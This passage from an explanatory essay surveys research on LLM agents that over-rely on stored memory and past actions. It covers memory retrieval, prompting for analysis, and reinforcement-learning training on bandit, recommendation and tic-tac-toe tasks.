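The simplest remedy for an agent that copies its past actions is to show it fewer of them. Agents that work on many tasks often store past attempts and retrieve the ones that look relevant. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output was often very similar to the stored output. Thorndike called a similar effect assimilation. Copying the stored output helps when it was right and the tasks are alike, but not when they differ in a detail that changes the answer.

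*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent consistently solved without a memory and failed with one. In 52 per cent of these failures, the agent had followed a particular item in its memory, most often a wrong one. Removing the memory would still have been a poor solution, because the agent scored 10.7 points higher on average with WikiTrace, a system that links stored advice to evidence, than with no memory. It also scored 3.2 points higher with WikiTrace than with the same advice alone, and the rate at which memory turned successes into failures fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. Some of the remaining failures are probably due to chance, since even an agent without a memory sometimes fails a task that it solved on an earlier run.

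A long history can also do harm because it gives a model more to react to. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examined social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. Longer histories often led the agents into cycles of retaliation. To find the cause, the researchers cleaned up the recorded history, removed the agents' reasoning, and fine-tuned an agent to think about future consequences. The fine-tuning reduced the loss of cooperation, and the benefit carried over to other games without further training.

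Retaliation is a response to what another player did, so it differs from repeating a rewarded action. But the result suggests that a long history is less harmful to an agent that looks ahead. Looking ahead would be a better solution for Frogger than shortening the history, because the model could still use its record to learn how the cars move.

Shortening the history can also remove the wrong parts. Llama 3.1 8B became much more accurate at answering bank customers' messages when a program deleted only its failed answers from the history. Deleting the whole history made chemistry agents explore more, but didn't reliably improve their results. Changing the history could not have helped gpt-oss-20b avoid moving into walls, because it had no history.

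### Prompts that ask for analysis

Asking a model to analyse its options before acting helps only sometimes. Gemma 2 explored more when it wrote out its reasoning, but the 27B model didn't press the untried buttons even when given detailed instructions to follow UCB. In Frogger, o3-mini still moved into cars, although the usual prompt included an instruction to consider every action and why it was or wasn't the best.

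An instruction may work better if it turns the right analysis into a simple rule, such as the one that told DeepSeek V4 Pro to switch tools after a failure. But that rule did little for two weaker models.

Another approach is to put the result of the analysis in the prompt. In tic-tac-toe, Schmied and colleagues listed the legal moves at each turn while training the 2B model to play against a random opponent. The model averaged 0.75, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Without the list, it averaged only 0.45, even though it could have worked out the legal moves from the board. A Frogger program could list the neighbouring squares that will be occupied at the next step. If the model still moved into one of them, misreading the coordinates could no longer explain the mistake.

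Changing the order of the prompt made less difference. The researchers put the history before or after the instructions, and the 2B model soon stopped trying new buttons in every version. When the model reasoned in writing, it did best with the history at the end.

### Training the model to act better

Training gives the largest measured improvements, though mostly in small models. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning on bandit games. The model wrote its reasoning and pressed a button, and the algorithm made that reasoning and press more likely if high rewards followed over the rest of the game. They penalized replies without a valid button, and tested the models on bandits not used in training.

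With ten buttons, training raised the share of buttons that the 2B model tried by about 12 percentage points. It also weakened the model's frequency bias. With artificial histories of up to ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time after training, down from 70 per cent. Only about 8 points of this drop went to the greedy button, and the other 27 went to buttons that were neither frequent nor greedy. Training therefore mostly made the model more likely to try other buttons, and only slightly more likely to follow the best rewards. Across all lengths of history, it still chose the most frequent button 67 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent before training.

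Training generally lowered regret for both model sizes, although in one setting the 9B model did better without it. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the trained model's extra exploration may have lost more reward than it could gain back within 50 presses.

The researchers found similar gains in a film recommendation task. The prompt described a user and listed numbers representing the user's tastes, and the model had to recommend one of several films. Before training, the 2B model barely matched random choice despite having this information. After training, it did about as well as a version of UCB designed for such tasks. In tic-tac-toe, its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search algorithm, it lost nearly every game before training and averaged 0 afterward, the score for a draw.

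Written reasoning was important to this training. The 2B model trained to press buttons without it barely matched the untrained model with it. Allowing the 2B model 512 tokens per reply instead of 256 raised it to the level of the trained 9B model. Adding a training reward of 1 for each new button also made it explore more, raising coverage from 50 to 70 per cent.

When the researchers instead trained the model on games played by UCB, its regret came close to UCB's, whether or not the examples included the calculations. A model can therefore learn to choose well without writing out an analysis. Such training also risks making a model greedier, as happened with the Qwen agent that learned to match UCB's choices.

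Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap only in the 27B model, and the training results are for the two smaller models, which had struggled to calculate UCB values at all. They don't report measuring the gap after training. The trained models may have become better at acting on a correct analysis, they may have learned to analyze better, or they may simply have become more inclined to try new buttons.
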